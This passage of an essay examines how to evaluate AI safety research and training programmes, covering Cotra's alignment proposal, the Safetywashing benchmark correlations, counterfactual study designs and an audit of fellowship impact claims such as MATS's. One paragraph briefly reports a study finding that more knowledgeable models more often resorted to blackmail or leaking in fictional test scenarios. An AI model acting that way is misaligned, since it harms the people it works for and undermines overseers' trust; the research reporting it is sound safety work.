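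Larger models and capabilities research do not meet the condition that a project give little help to raw capabilities. Cotra considered whether impressive demonstrations from the empirical alignment work she proposed might attract more money to AI in general. She estimated that AI as a whole received about a hundred times as much effort as this work, so each extra dollar spent on it would have to draw in about a hundred dollars of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the alignment work. She thought this unlikely, although the worry still reduced her enthusiasm somewhat. Her estimate covers hype and investment, but not the chance that a technique developed for alignment will directly make models more capable.

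A skill may be valuable even though the project is an expensive way to teach it, so it matters whether a cheaper route exists. Cotra noted that training a large model from scratch costs orders of magnitude more than training an existing one further, so a team that only wants experience with human feedback has no reason to build a bigger model. Segerie similarly criticized interpretability for trying to serve too many aims at once when people could pursue each one separately and more directly. By the same reasoning, if the aim is to produce engineers who can run a human-feedback study, a funder should ask why a three-month course would not do. A defender might answer that people learn to deal with real problems only on a real project, which may well be true but needs evidence.

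Some of these properties can conflict. If companies will eventually use human feedback to control very capable models, practising it now closely resembles the later task, but companies also have a reason to practise it themselves. Cotra's solution was to focus on going beyond what human judges can recognise unaided, which she thought had less commercial appeal.

### Cotra's answer on commercial motives

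Cotra anticipated the objection that her proposal sounded suspiciously like telling altruists to make profitable products. She replied in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that the work would differ from profit-seeking in three ways:

- It would make models of a fixed size more helpful, where a company would often just use a larger model.
- It would seek out difficult problems, where a company would pick the easiest tasks that pay.
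- It would look for techniques that apply across many subjects and to much larger models, where a company would be content with shortcuts specific to its product.

The rule about model size excludes scaling but does little to exclude product tuning, because the company with the chatbot may also work with a model of fixed size. The preference for difficult problems is a much better test. A company that wants a good coding assistant will hire expert programmers to judge its output, and only someone interested in supervision would deliberately use people who can't code. An outsider can check the project plan to see who will judge the output.

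The marker about general techniques looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Cotra was thinking of businesses such as self-driving cars, where hand-written rules for one product made sense. But a company that sells a general-purpose assistant clearly benefits from methods that work for any subject and will still work on its next, larger model.

A further problem is that these markers describe the project better than the capacity it leaves behind. Sandwiching is a different experiment from tuning a chatbot and would produce different findings, but teams doing either learn to select judges, train them, check their work and build a platform. The skill most specific to sandwiching is using models to help people judge things they don't understand. To favour her proposal over commercial work, Cotra's know-how argument has to rest mainly on that skill, or on her separate claim that the experience is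 more valuable when the people who gain it worry about long-run risk.

Later developments fit this reading. In a review posted under Cotra's article about twenty months later, an admiring commenter wrote that there had not been much sandwiching work, while "a small cottage industry" had grown up around tuning language models with RLHF. The commenter suspected that researchers were not much rewarded for deliberately handicapping themselves to understand a problem better. The main follow-up they knew of was from Sam Bowman's group, which was working on a version of sandwiching without human participants. One reader's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the general know-how spread without the experiment that was meant to distinguish the proposal.

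Cotra was more careful about careers than about know-how. She thought the career benefits of pioneering this work were not enough to justify it on their own, but could "tip the scales". This is a sensible role for them, since a small advantage should decide a choice only when the other considerations are nearly balanced. Even then, the alternative must lack that advantage. Impressive results might tip the choice between a hands-on project and conceptual research, as Cotra intended, but not the choice between two hands-on projects that would look equally good on a CV.

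### Safety scores that track general capability

Measurement can help show whether a project does something other than improve models in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the benchmarks that researchers use to show progress on safety. They worried that a developer could train a larger model that scores higher on these benchmarks and present the higher scores as an advance in safety.

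They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on what the models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning had most in common. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The table gives some of the results, arranged so that a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

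| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
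| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. Verbal arguments did not reliably identify which ones. For example, two common calibration scores had correlations with general capability of 0.20 and 0.96, because the second also rewards accuracy. They suggested that safetywashing happens partly because researchers describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and partly because people tend to count whatever a safety team produces as safety research.

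The study measured benchmarks, not skills. It is still relevant because teams practise whatever raises their score. If a larger model would raise the score just as well, the team may be learning what any product team learns, and those skills are no reason to favour the alignment project. But a high correlation across different models does not show that a technique is useless when researchers hold the model fixed, as Cotra's proposal requires. According to the study, rules like this one can work in principle, but researchers had often ignored them once a benchmark became popular. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it can't settle the argument between Ngo and Segerie.

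Those results describe chat models from 2024 and earlier. More recent studies, mostly of AI agents that act through software tools, have less uniform results. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and a measure of how far models avoid unsafe actions. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight models operating phones, capability correlated at 0.91 with one measure and at 0.24 with a measure of conditional safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several reports that more capable models are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave unprompted, though it treats them as preliminary and did not verify them.

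*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful follow-up for a funder because it shows how unstable these figures can be. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. In an expanded group of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether the relationship had changed. The correlation between two of the safety benchmarks was −0.64 among seven models, an apparent trade-off, but +0.02 among 18.

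An applicant who says that a project improves safety and not just capability should therefore name the benchmark and report its correlation with capability across as many models as possible, because a correlation from only half a dozen models is not convincing.

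## Choosing a comparison and a study design

The sandwiching team's guess about how comparable engineers would have fared without the project is a counterfactual. Nobody can observe that outcome directly, because an engineer can't both join a project and not join it. Evaluators instead look for other people whose careers show roughly what would have happened, and some ways of finding them are much better than others.

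Most of the methods come from research on grants, fellowships and training programmes, which pick people from a long list of applicants. The methods are easiest to explain for a programme that trains people for AI safety work, and a funder would need to adapt them somewhat to use them on a research project.

### What might have happened anyway

Suppose a software engineer completes a safety fellowship, and a safety organisation hires her six months later. The organisers count her as a success, but there are four counterfactuals under which the fellowship could have had a smaller effect than that suggests, or none.

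She might have entered the field anyway, as many people who win competitive places would. If her career owes more to the qualities the organisers selected for than to the help they gave her, they are seeing a selection effect.

Someone equally good might have filled the role. This displacement is easy to miss because the programme's records don't include the person who didn't get the job. How much it matters depends on what that person did next. If other safety employers were struggling to hire, the runner-up took one of those jobs and the field still gained a researcher. If there were many applicants and few jobs, someone further down the queue gave up on the field, and the fellowship only changed who works in it. Weronika Żurek reviewed the field's talent constraints and judged that it was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. She also estimated that research programmes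 would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone. If she is right, displacement is most likely among junior researchers, the people most programmes train.

Employers know more about displacement than participants do. An evaluator could ask them how long vacancies stay open, how often they advertise them again and why searches fail. The evaluator could also ask hiring managers, at the time of each hire, what they would have done if the candidate had not applied. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came close to this when it reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. A programme that teaches candidates nothing may still save employers the work of finding and vetting them, but that benefit is different from adding people to the field.

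She might have done other useful work. If she would otherwise have spent the year on AI policy, the field gained a researcher but lost a policy analyst. If she would have been making models more capable, a job count might understate the value of moving her. The mentors could also have spent those hours on their own research.

Without the fellowship, a fellow might have joined the same organisation a year later, in which case the fellowship contributed about one extra year of her work. Ryan Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the sole reason anyone is hired. For a programme with that goal, evaluators should compare how long people took to get their first safety job.

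### Asking participants, and following their careers

The cheapest method is to ask alumni whether they would be in the field without the programme. They can describe what they had planned, and they sometimes mention effects an evaluator would not have thought to measure, such as a chance conversation that led to a new organisation. But they can only guess what they would have done without the programme, and people who enjoyed a programme tend to believe it helped. Alumni who reply may also differ from those who don't.

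Evaluators can look up what alumni did, since jobs and publications are mostly public. This covers people who ignore surveys, and it shows where alumni went and how quickly, but not why. Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, but still called for someone to estimate how many would have entered AI safety without the fellowships. Jamie Bernardi, who ran a large introductory course on the subject, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so nobody will ever know which later steps the course caused. That is too pessimistic, because organisers can also follow people who did not take part.

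Fodor and Tidmarsh did this for EAGxAustralia 2023, a Melbourne conference for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They surveyed attendees before the conference and about six months after it, and asked the same questions of people who had contact with the movement but did not attend. Their method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among attendees. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, the result is the conference's effect.

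Of 20 numerical measures, including friendships in the movement, priorities, volunteering and job applications, only donations showed a statistically significant difference. Average donations over the previous six months rose by 43 Australian dollars among attendees and fell by 1,263 dollars in the comparison group, a difference of 1,306 dollars. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this was spurious, rather than a sign that the conference had stopped people from halving their donations. Many Australians donate in June, just before the tax year ends, and the September survey covered June while the March one did not. When they removed three large donors from the comparison group, the difference fell to 341 dollars and was no longer significant.

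This happened because the two groups differed from the start. Attendees had gone to an average of 5.7 events in the previous six months and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 3.1 events and 4.9 friends for the others. The others had donated about three times as much as attendees. Subtraction removes a constant difference between the groups, but it doesn't remove one that varies with the time of year.

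The finding of no effect is also weaker than it sounds, because only 78 people completed both surveys after about 42% of each group dropped out. According to a power calculation posted in response, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points on the attitude and behaviour scales, and would have needed 200 people per group to raise that to 80%. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought that asking attendees directly would overestimate the impact, that their own method would probably underestimate it, and that evaluators should use both. The study cost about 4,000 Australian dollars and took 100 hours of work, so it would be cheap to repeat on a larger scale.

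### Comparing people on either side of the line

Most training programmes already have a better comparison group in their application records. They score their applicants and reject most of them, and the highest-scoring applicants they reject are probably much like the lowest-scoring ones they admit. A near-miss comparison compares the later outcomes of these two groups.

The comparison depends on the scores being a poor guide to small differences in ability. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, collected one senior researcher's retrospective assessment of 60 junior researchers, which rated each person's promise initially and again later on a ten-point scale. The average change was 0.05 points, so the first ratings were about right overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so about a third of the ratings probably rose or fell by more than that. The two strongest performers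 had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

If these changes are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, someone who starts half a point ahead of another person has about a 40% chance of ending up behind, and someone who starts three points ahead has about a 6% chance. So the ranking is useful for comparing people far apart on the list, but of very little use for comparing neighbours. The evidence is only one person's judgment in hindsight, but it fits what happens with larger grants. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that, among US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants that had all scored well, a panel with money for half of them would have funded a grant in the top half by citations only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random.

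Applicants just above the admission cutoff are still likely to be slightly better than those just below it, so the comparison is biased in favour of the programme. If the people admitted do no better than the best of those rejected, that is strong evidence against a large effect. For example, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian scientists who won these grants showed no greater increase in articles or citations than rejected applicants.

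The most common objection from people in AI safety is that there is no time. Kidd argues that advanced AI may be only a few years away and that every cohort counts. This is a reasonable objection to a new experiment, but a near-miss comparison can use past applicants. Their scores already exist, enough time has passed to see their results, and the next cohort doesn't have to change. Evaluators would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis, because applicants gave their details for a selection decision, and they should keep names out of the analysis.

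A backward-looking study is also easy to bias. Organisers could run it privately and publish it only if the results looked good. To guard against this, they can announce the study beforehand and specify the outcomes, the date and the width of the band around the line. It also helps if the person who classifies each career doesn't know who got in.

### How a cutoff can reveal an effect

A regression discontinuity design uses the same line but allows for the fact that higher-scoring applicants do better anyway. It works like this:

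1. Reviewers score every applicant before anyone is admitted.
2. The organisers admit those who score above a cutoff and reject those below it.
3. Later, evaluators record the same outcome for everyone, such as whether each person works on AI safety eighteen months after the decision.
4. They plot the outcome against the score and fit one line to the rejected applicants and another to those admitted.
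5. They extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them there.

Suppose the cutoff is 70 points out of 100. Among rejected applicants, 25% of those who scored 60 work in safety, and the share rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, reaching 35% at the cutoff. Among admitted applicants, 65% of those who scored 80 work in safety, and the share falls to 55% at the cutoff. The estimated effect is the difference at the cutoff, 20 percentage points. If the typical admitted person scored 80 and the typical rejected person 60, comparing the two groups would have shown a gap of 40 percentage points, half of which comes from selection.

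The reasoning holds only if nothing except admission changes suddenly at 70, and if nobody can raise a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 71. Evaluators can partly check this by testing whether achievements from before the decision jump at the cutoff, and whether outcomes jump at other scores, where admission does not change. Neither should.

The clearest precedent is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), which studied a Dutch grant scheme for recent PhD graduates in which every winner had a higher score than every loser. It compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. About 26% of these winners later won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the losers. Eight years on, the winners had received about €180,000 more in later research funding, not counting the original €250,000 grant, and were more likely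 to have become full professors (28% against 19%). Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ significantly in later funding.

Yet publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff, before or after the competition. As far as Bol and colleagues could measure, the grant changed who got money and posts but not the research. An evaluator who counted only jobs would have concluded that the grant made people better scientists. The capacity-building argument is about skill, so a study of a safety fellowship should measure the work people can do as well as their job titles.

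Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the near-miss losers applied for the mid-career grant, against 59% of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that this difference wasn't due to losers leaving academia or the country. If rejection discourages people, a near-miss study counts some of that harm as a benefit of the programme, and so overstates the benefit of having a programme at all. A near-miss study can also understate the benefit if applicants rejected from one AI safety fellowship get into another, because it then measures only how much better the first fellowship is than the second.

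The Dutch figures may be unusually large. A later attempt to replicate them across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America found that about 20% of applicants just above the funding line won later funding, against 18% just below it. The larger study estimated where most of the lines were, because few of the programmes used a strict cutoff.

### When the cutoff does not settle who gets in

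Few programmes follow their scores exactly. If the score only makes admission more likely, evaluators can use a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of admission:

effect of admission = jump in outcome ÷ jump in chance of admission

If the share working in safety jumps by 12 percentage points at the cutoff and the chance of admission jumps by 60 percentage points, the estimated effect of admission on people whose admission depended on the score is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 percentage points.

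Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, applied this to Start-Up Chile, a government programme for young companies. Like a fellowship, it takes people in cohorts and scores their applications. Participants got about $40,000 in cash and shared office space for six months. Each of the later cohorts also held a pitch competition, through which about a fifth of participants won monthly guidance meetings and introductions to useful contacts.

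The researchers studied 3,258 applicants using two cutoffs, one for the programme and one for the schooling. At the programme cutoff, they found no evidence that cash and office space affected fundraising, size or survival. At the schooling cutoff, companies admitted to the schooling were 21% more likely to raise further finance, and average staff rose from 0.9 to 1.8. The researchers collected outcomes from the web for every applicant, including the rejected ones, and also ran surveys.

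This study is probably the most useful precedent for organisers who already believe their programme works, because it shows which part of the package produces the benefit. A safety fellowship offers a stipend, an office, peers and a mentor, and its organisers could test in the same way whether the cheaper parts would be enough. But being picked for the schooling also advertised a company to investors, and the design can't separate that effect from the effect of what the founders learned. Only 59 companies received the schooling, and Leatherbee sat on the advisory board of the programme being studied during the research.

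Discretion in choosing winners can also make a regression discontinuity design invalid. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used this design to study NIH postdoctoral fellowships, and found that winning one raised publications by about 20% over the next five years. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) later interviewed NIH staff for *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, and found that reviewers' scores were only the first stage, after which officials chose among the better applications according to their institute's priorities. About one in eight decisions between 1996 and 2008 went against the order of the scores, and they concluded that neither the ordinary nor the fuzzy design was valid there.

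Researchers matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Before matching, 25.6% of fellows and 12.6% of other applicants later won an NIH research grant, a gap of 13 percentage points. Matching reduced the gap to between 4.0 and 6.3 points, so selection seems to account for more than half of it. The true effect may be smaller still, because matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

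The same difficulty arises wherever mentors choose their own fellows. Kidd says that mentors, not staff, decide who gets into MATS, that they are volunteers, and that the best of them only want to work with the strongest applicants. There may be no single score that decides admission. But each mentor usually has a shortlist, so an evaluator can compare the person a mentor picked with the person the same mentor would have taken next. Mentors who haven't recorded their order of preference can start doing so and still choose whom they supervise.

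### The people a cutoff study never compares

A cutoff study estimates a programme's effect on people near the cutoff, but most of the programme's value may come from its strongest participants. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, says that the best three participants in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined. People just below the cutoff aren't comparable to those top participants, so the study might find no effect even if the programme were very valuable.

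Outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the programme may have made little difference to whether they entered the field. This argument is weaker for rarer outcomes. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS. Someone like him might have got a safety job anyway but never started an organisation.

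Chan's ratings suggest another reply, since neither of the two best performers had stood out at first. If programmes often misjudge their applicants, some future stars will be close to the cutoff and the study will include them. However, the ML4Good organiser could recall no participant who entered in the bottom tenth and finished in the top tenth. Both observations cover too few people to settle the question. A cutoff study can reliably help a funder decide whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70, because the extra people would come from just below the cutoff. To decide whether the programme should exist, a funder also needs evidence about the top participants, and the best available may be detailed case histories that include the views of colleagues and funders.

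### Drawing lots

A lottery among qualified applicants gives the cleanest comparison. The organisers exclude applicants who are clearly not ready, draw lots for places among the rest, and follow winners and losers for the same length of time. Because chance decides who gets in, any initial differences between the groups in talent, motivation or anything else, recorded or not, are due to luck. The result applies to strong applicants as well as marginal ones if both enter the draw.

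People find this design the hardest to accept. It seems unfair that the best applicant could lose out to chance, and Kidd worries that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of the most valuable mentors. A partial lottery avoids much of this. The organisers admit the obvious choices and draw lots only among applicants they can't confidently rank, for whom the usual decision is already partly chance. If they explain the rules beforehand, everyone gets the process they signed up for, and the losers could receive a letter saying that they had qualified. Mentors need not take anyone they don't want, and a mentor torn between two candidates can name both and toss a coin. But a partial lottery leaves out the top applicants, so, like a cutoff study, it can't show how much the programme helps them.

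Kidd doubted that a randomised cohort would be worth the trouble, but he accepted that one might help in comparing fellowships with other ways of spending money, and might help staff like him move to more useful work. Those are fairly large benefits for a funder.

Even a perfect lottery can't detect displacement, which will distort the result when jobs are scarce. Suppose 200 qualified applicants are competing for exactly 100 jobs in the field, and 100 of them win places on the programme. Without the programme, employers would have hired 50 of the winners and 50 of the losers. With it, they prefer trained people and hire 70 winners and 30 losers. The study shows a gap of 40 percentage points, but the field still employs 100 people, although the programme may have improved the quality of those hires. Near-miss and cutoff studies have the same problem, so evaluators also need to ask employers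 about displacement.

### How many people a study needs

The usual standard is a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. For two groups of equal size, with success rates p₁ and p₂ and an average rate of p, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

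The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 70% of admitted applicants and 50% of near misses end up in safety work, p is 60% and n is about 93. The last column of the table assumes a programme that can supply 15 admitted applicants and 15 near misses in every cohort.

| Admitted in safety work | Near misses in safety work | People per group | Cohorts needed |
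|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 38 | 3 |
| 70% | 50% | 93 | 7 |
| 65% | 50% | 169 | 12 |
| 60% | 50% | 387 | 26 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. A regression discontinuity usually needs several times more still, because it has to estimate the slope on each side of the cutoff as well as the gap. Most AI safety programmes take between a dozen and about a hundred people at a time, so few could run a convincing study alone. Several programmes could pool their applicants if they agreed on an outcome and a date for measuring it, but they would learn more about the programmes as a group than about any one of them.

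A study that is too small is dangerous mainly because people misread a non-significant result. With 30 people in each group and true rates of 70% and 50%, the test would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. Someone who gave the programme a 50% chance of having an effect that large should lower that estimate only to about 41% after a non-significant result. Funders also don't have to decide by the 5% threshold. They can look at the range of effects the data allow and ask whether they would renew the grant if the true effect were at the low end.

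### Applying these designs to a research project

All these designs test programmes. It is harder to test whether a particular alignment experiment built capacity this way, because an experiment has only a few staff, who are hired for their ability. The sandwiching team could compare its four engineers with the candidates it shortlisted but did not hire. However, if the outcome were simply whether each person had run their own study, the comparison would need 93 engineers, which would take 24 teams of that size.

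A funder that supports many projects can use its own grant decisions as the cutoff. It would score proposals and follow the teams just above and just below the line, as Bol and colleagues did with individual scientists. It would need a great many proposals, and it would have to check which of the unfunded teams found money elsewhere and did the work anyway.

The other way is to measure skill directly, with a score instead of a yes or no. Before the project starts, the hired engineers and the runners-up could take the same practical test, such as finding a planted fault in a model, and then take a different version a year later. If a year on the project raises scores by a full standard deviation more than a year in another job, about 16 people per group, or four teams, would be enough to detect the difference. That is a large effect to hope for, and the funder would have to pay the runners-up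 to take the test. But the test would compare the project with the jobs that similar engineers actually took, and the team's claim relied on a guess for that comparison.

Such a comparison captures only the know-how that stays with the staff. If the team publishes a good guide to managing human judges, the runners-up can read it too, and the gap between the groups narrows even though more people have gained the skill.

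## What training programmes' own figures show

In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited the public claims of 17 training programmes and found that none had published a near-miss comparison. The programmes included fellowships such as MATS and LASR Labs, the ARENA bootcamp, the course provider BlueDot Impact, and AI Safety Camp. The auditor was new to AI safety and had no stake in any programme. They used an AI system to find the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

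| What a programme could publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed its counterfactual relied on participants' own views of what would have happened without it. The auditor estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes. One commenter, writing from a global health perspective, suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. A study would need 93 narrowly rejected applicants to tell a 70% success rate from a 50% one, and paying them would cost less than $5,000.

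Some published percentages are hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain how it traced them. LASR Labs claims in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83 alumni), but in a donation appeal. Neither LASR nor Talos had published an impact report. Several organisations also gave different figures for the same outcome in different places, which the auditor attributed to updates rather than dishonesty.

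### Replies to the audit

The auditor noticed that the organisations with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never held a grant from a major funder, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect. He believed the camp commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had no such incentive. He may well be right. The pattern also has at least one exception, since MATS has the most money of the group by his account and the auditor considered it one of the most transparent.

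Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has done several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but has never published them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He thought its staff might judge impact better than an outside evaluator because they follow the research closely, though he later clarified that he would prefer a capable independent team if one existed. Another commenter objected that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best grant available, which is different from finding out what a programme caused. The commenter drew a comparison with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that relies on specialists to measure whether a treatment works before it recommends the charities that provide it.

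Outsiders can see only that Coefficient Giving kept funding MATS after these investigations. This is some evidence for MATS, since a funder that found it useless would presumably have stopped. But outsiders can't tell whether the investigators followed up any rejected applicants, and other funders can't use the investigations to compare MATS with other programmes. Coefficient Giving seems to see part of the problem. In a retrospective on its career grants, it said that applicants monitored their outcomes in widely varying ways and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

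One commenter made the loose capacity-building claim, arguing that programmes at this stage shouldn't worry about measuring whether they work and asserting that they do. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded more usefully to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, extrapolates to alumni who didn't reply, states a full cost per outcome and includes caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the courses. It has no comparison group yet but aims to add one for its next cohort.

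### The first MATS alumni survey

In 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni from its first cohorts. Of the 72 respondents (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment.

The response rate implies that MATS contacted about 157 people, so about 85 did not reply. The 78% is 56 people. If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Both extremes are very unlikely. But people who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it. If the missing alumni were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the true share would be about 57%. The programme could narrow this range by looking up the missing 85.

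MATS's best-known counterfactual figure also happens to be 78%, the share of respondents who said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Pooling these answers hides a great deal, because someone who sees a one-in-four chance can honestly say "possibly". Suppose "probably" means a 70% chance that the paper depended on MATS, and "possibly" means 25%. Then about 55% of respondents would owe their publication to the programme if everyone in the 78% had said "probably", but only about 20% would if everyone had said "possibly". Reporting the two answers separately would take no extra work.

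MATS says its main aim is speed, so the survey answers about time are more relevant. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also quoted Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation, who said that something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that it had arrived more than a year sooner. Hoogland was a participant in the programme and was judging his own history.

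The auditor thought the most significant finding was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be crediting its training with results that come from its selection. An earlier MATS survey had found a similar share, 35%. MATS used those answers to justify cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which freed enough money for about 18 more places.

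The finding is weaker evidence of selection than it first appears. Some alumni said that they had savings or a job to go back to, or that the free housing, food and office were enough. MATS pointed out that alumni were answering with hindsight, knowing how valuable the programme had been to them. Someone willing to come unpaid might have found another way into the field, but they might equally have been willing because they knew of no other way to get a mentor.

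A better guide is what participants expected before they had been through the programme. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 participants what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist:

- 24% would have been doing alignment research on their own, without a mentor.
- 13% would have been doing alignment research with a mentor.
- 21% would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment.
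- 13% would have been taking classes.

The remaining participants gave other answers. So by their own account, 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway. Subtracting this from the 78% of survey respondents who were working on alignment later gives 41 percentage points, a crude guess at how much MATS raised the share of its participants in the field. The guess is probably too high, because alumni who didn't reply are likely to have stayed in the field less often, and some of the people in companies and classrooms would have moved into alignment within a year or two. But some of those working alone would have given up without a mentor, which would make the true effect larger. The two percentages also come from separate surveys, which may have covered different people. Still, asking people beforehand takes little effort, and the other programmes could do the same.

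### What alumni say they gained

More recent figures come from MATS (2026), a website with 31 analyses of the fellowship's selection process, produced in May 2026 to help design the next round. The site doesn't name its author or publisher, but it is presumably an internal document, because whoever produced it had MATS's application records, mentors' ratings and survey answers.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. The analysis covered the 106 whose cohorts had application records and counted how many named each way the fellowship had helped them.

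| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer, but the written conclusions under this table state that contacts and CVs dominate the list and that alumni named skill less often. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a summary on the same site, repeats that alumni mostly credit contacts and CVs, "not direct skill development". Both are right only if the CV, the contacts and the reference count as one group, which has 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. The table's figures add up to 126, so some respondents gave more than one answer, and the 75 mentions may have come from as few as 30 people.

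This is mediocre evidence that the programme builds skills. Fewer than a third of respondents named skill, and the respondents were alumni who chose to answer, a group the site describes as skewed towards the engaged and successful. Alumni may have taken the skill for granted, or the programme may have admitted people who already had most of it.

The other benefits are real, but they support different claims. A stronger CV helps someone get a job, though they may only displace another applicant, and a fellowship adds less to a CV when thousands of other applicants have one. A mentor's reference is more useful to the field because it saves employers some vetting. Contacts can lead to collaborations that wouldn't have happened otherwise. But people can gain all of these without getting better at research, so job outcomes may reflect these benefits rather than improved research skills.

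The survey's employment figures are even less reliable. Across all cohorts in the table, about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so at least three-quarters would have to belong to both categories. That is possible if a company's safety team counts as both. But the write-up gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, while in the table it is at least 83% in every cohort. These figures are best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

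MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme to rate their own improvement on a ten-point scale. They reported average gains of 1.53 points in technical depth, 1.93 in breadth of knowledge and 1.35 in research taste, meaning judgment about what is worth investigating. These gains are plausible for a winter of intensive research, but 37% of the participants expected that they would have spent the winter on alignment research anyway, and they would have learned something from it. MATS did not ask them to estimate how much.

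Mentors' assessments avoid the problem of people grading themselves. Mentors in the same programme judged that 77% of the participants they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. These forecasts are about ability at the end of the programme, so they can't be used to measure improvement without the mentors' forecasts for the same people at the start.

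In later cohorts, mentors rated fellows on several qualities, and average scores stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation between fellows. The site attributes this to a halo effect, where a mentor who likes a fellow's work marks everything high. So the ratings probably can't separate research skill from being pleasant to work with. A blind test at the start and end of the programme would separate them better, and MATS already has some experience with testing, having long screened applicants with a coding exercise from the company CodeSignal.

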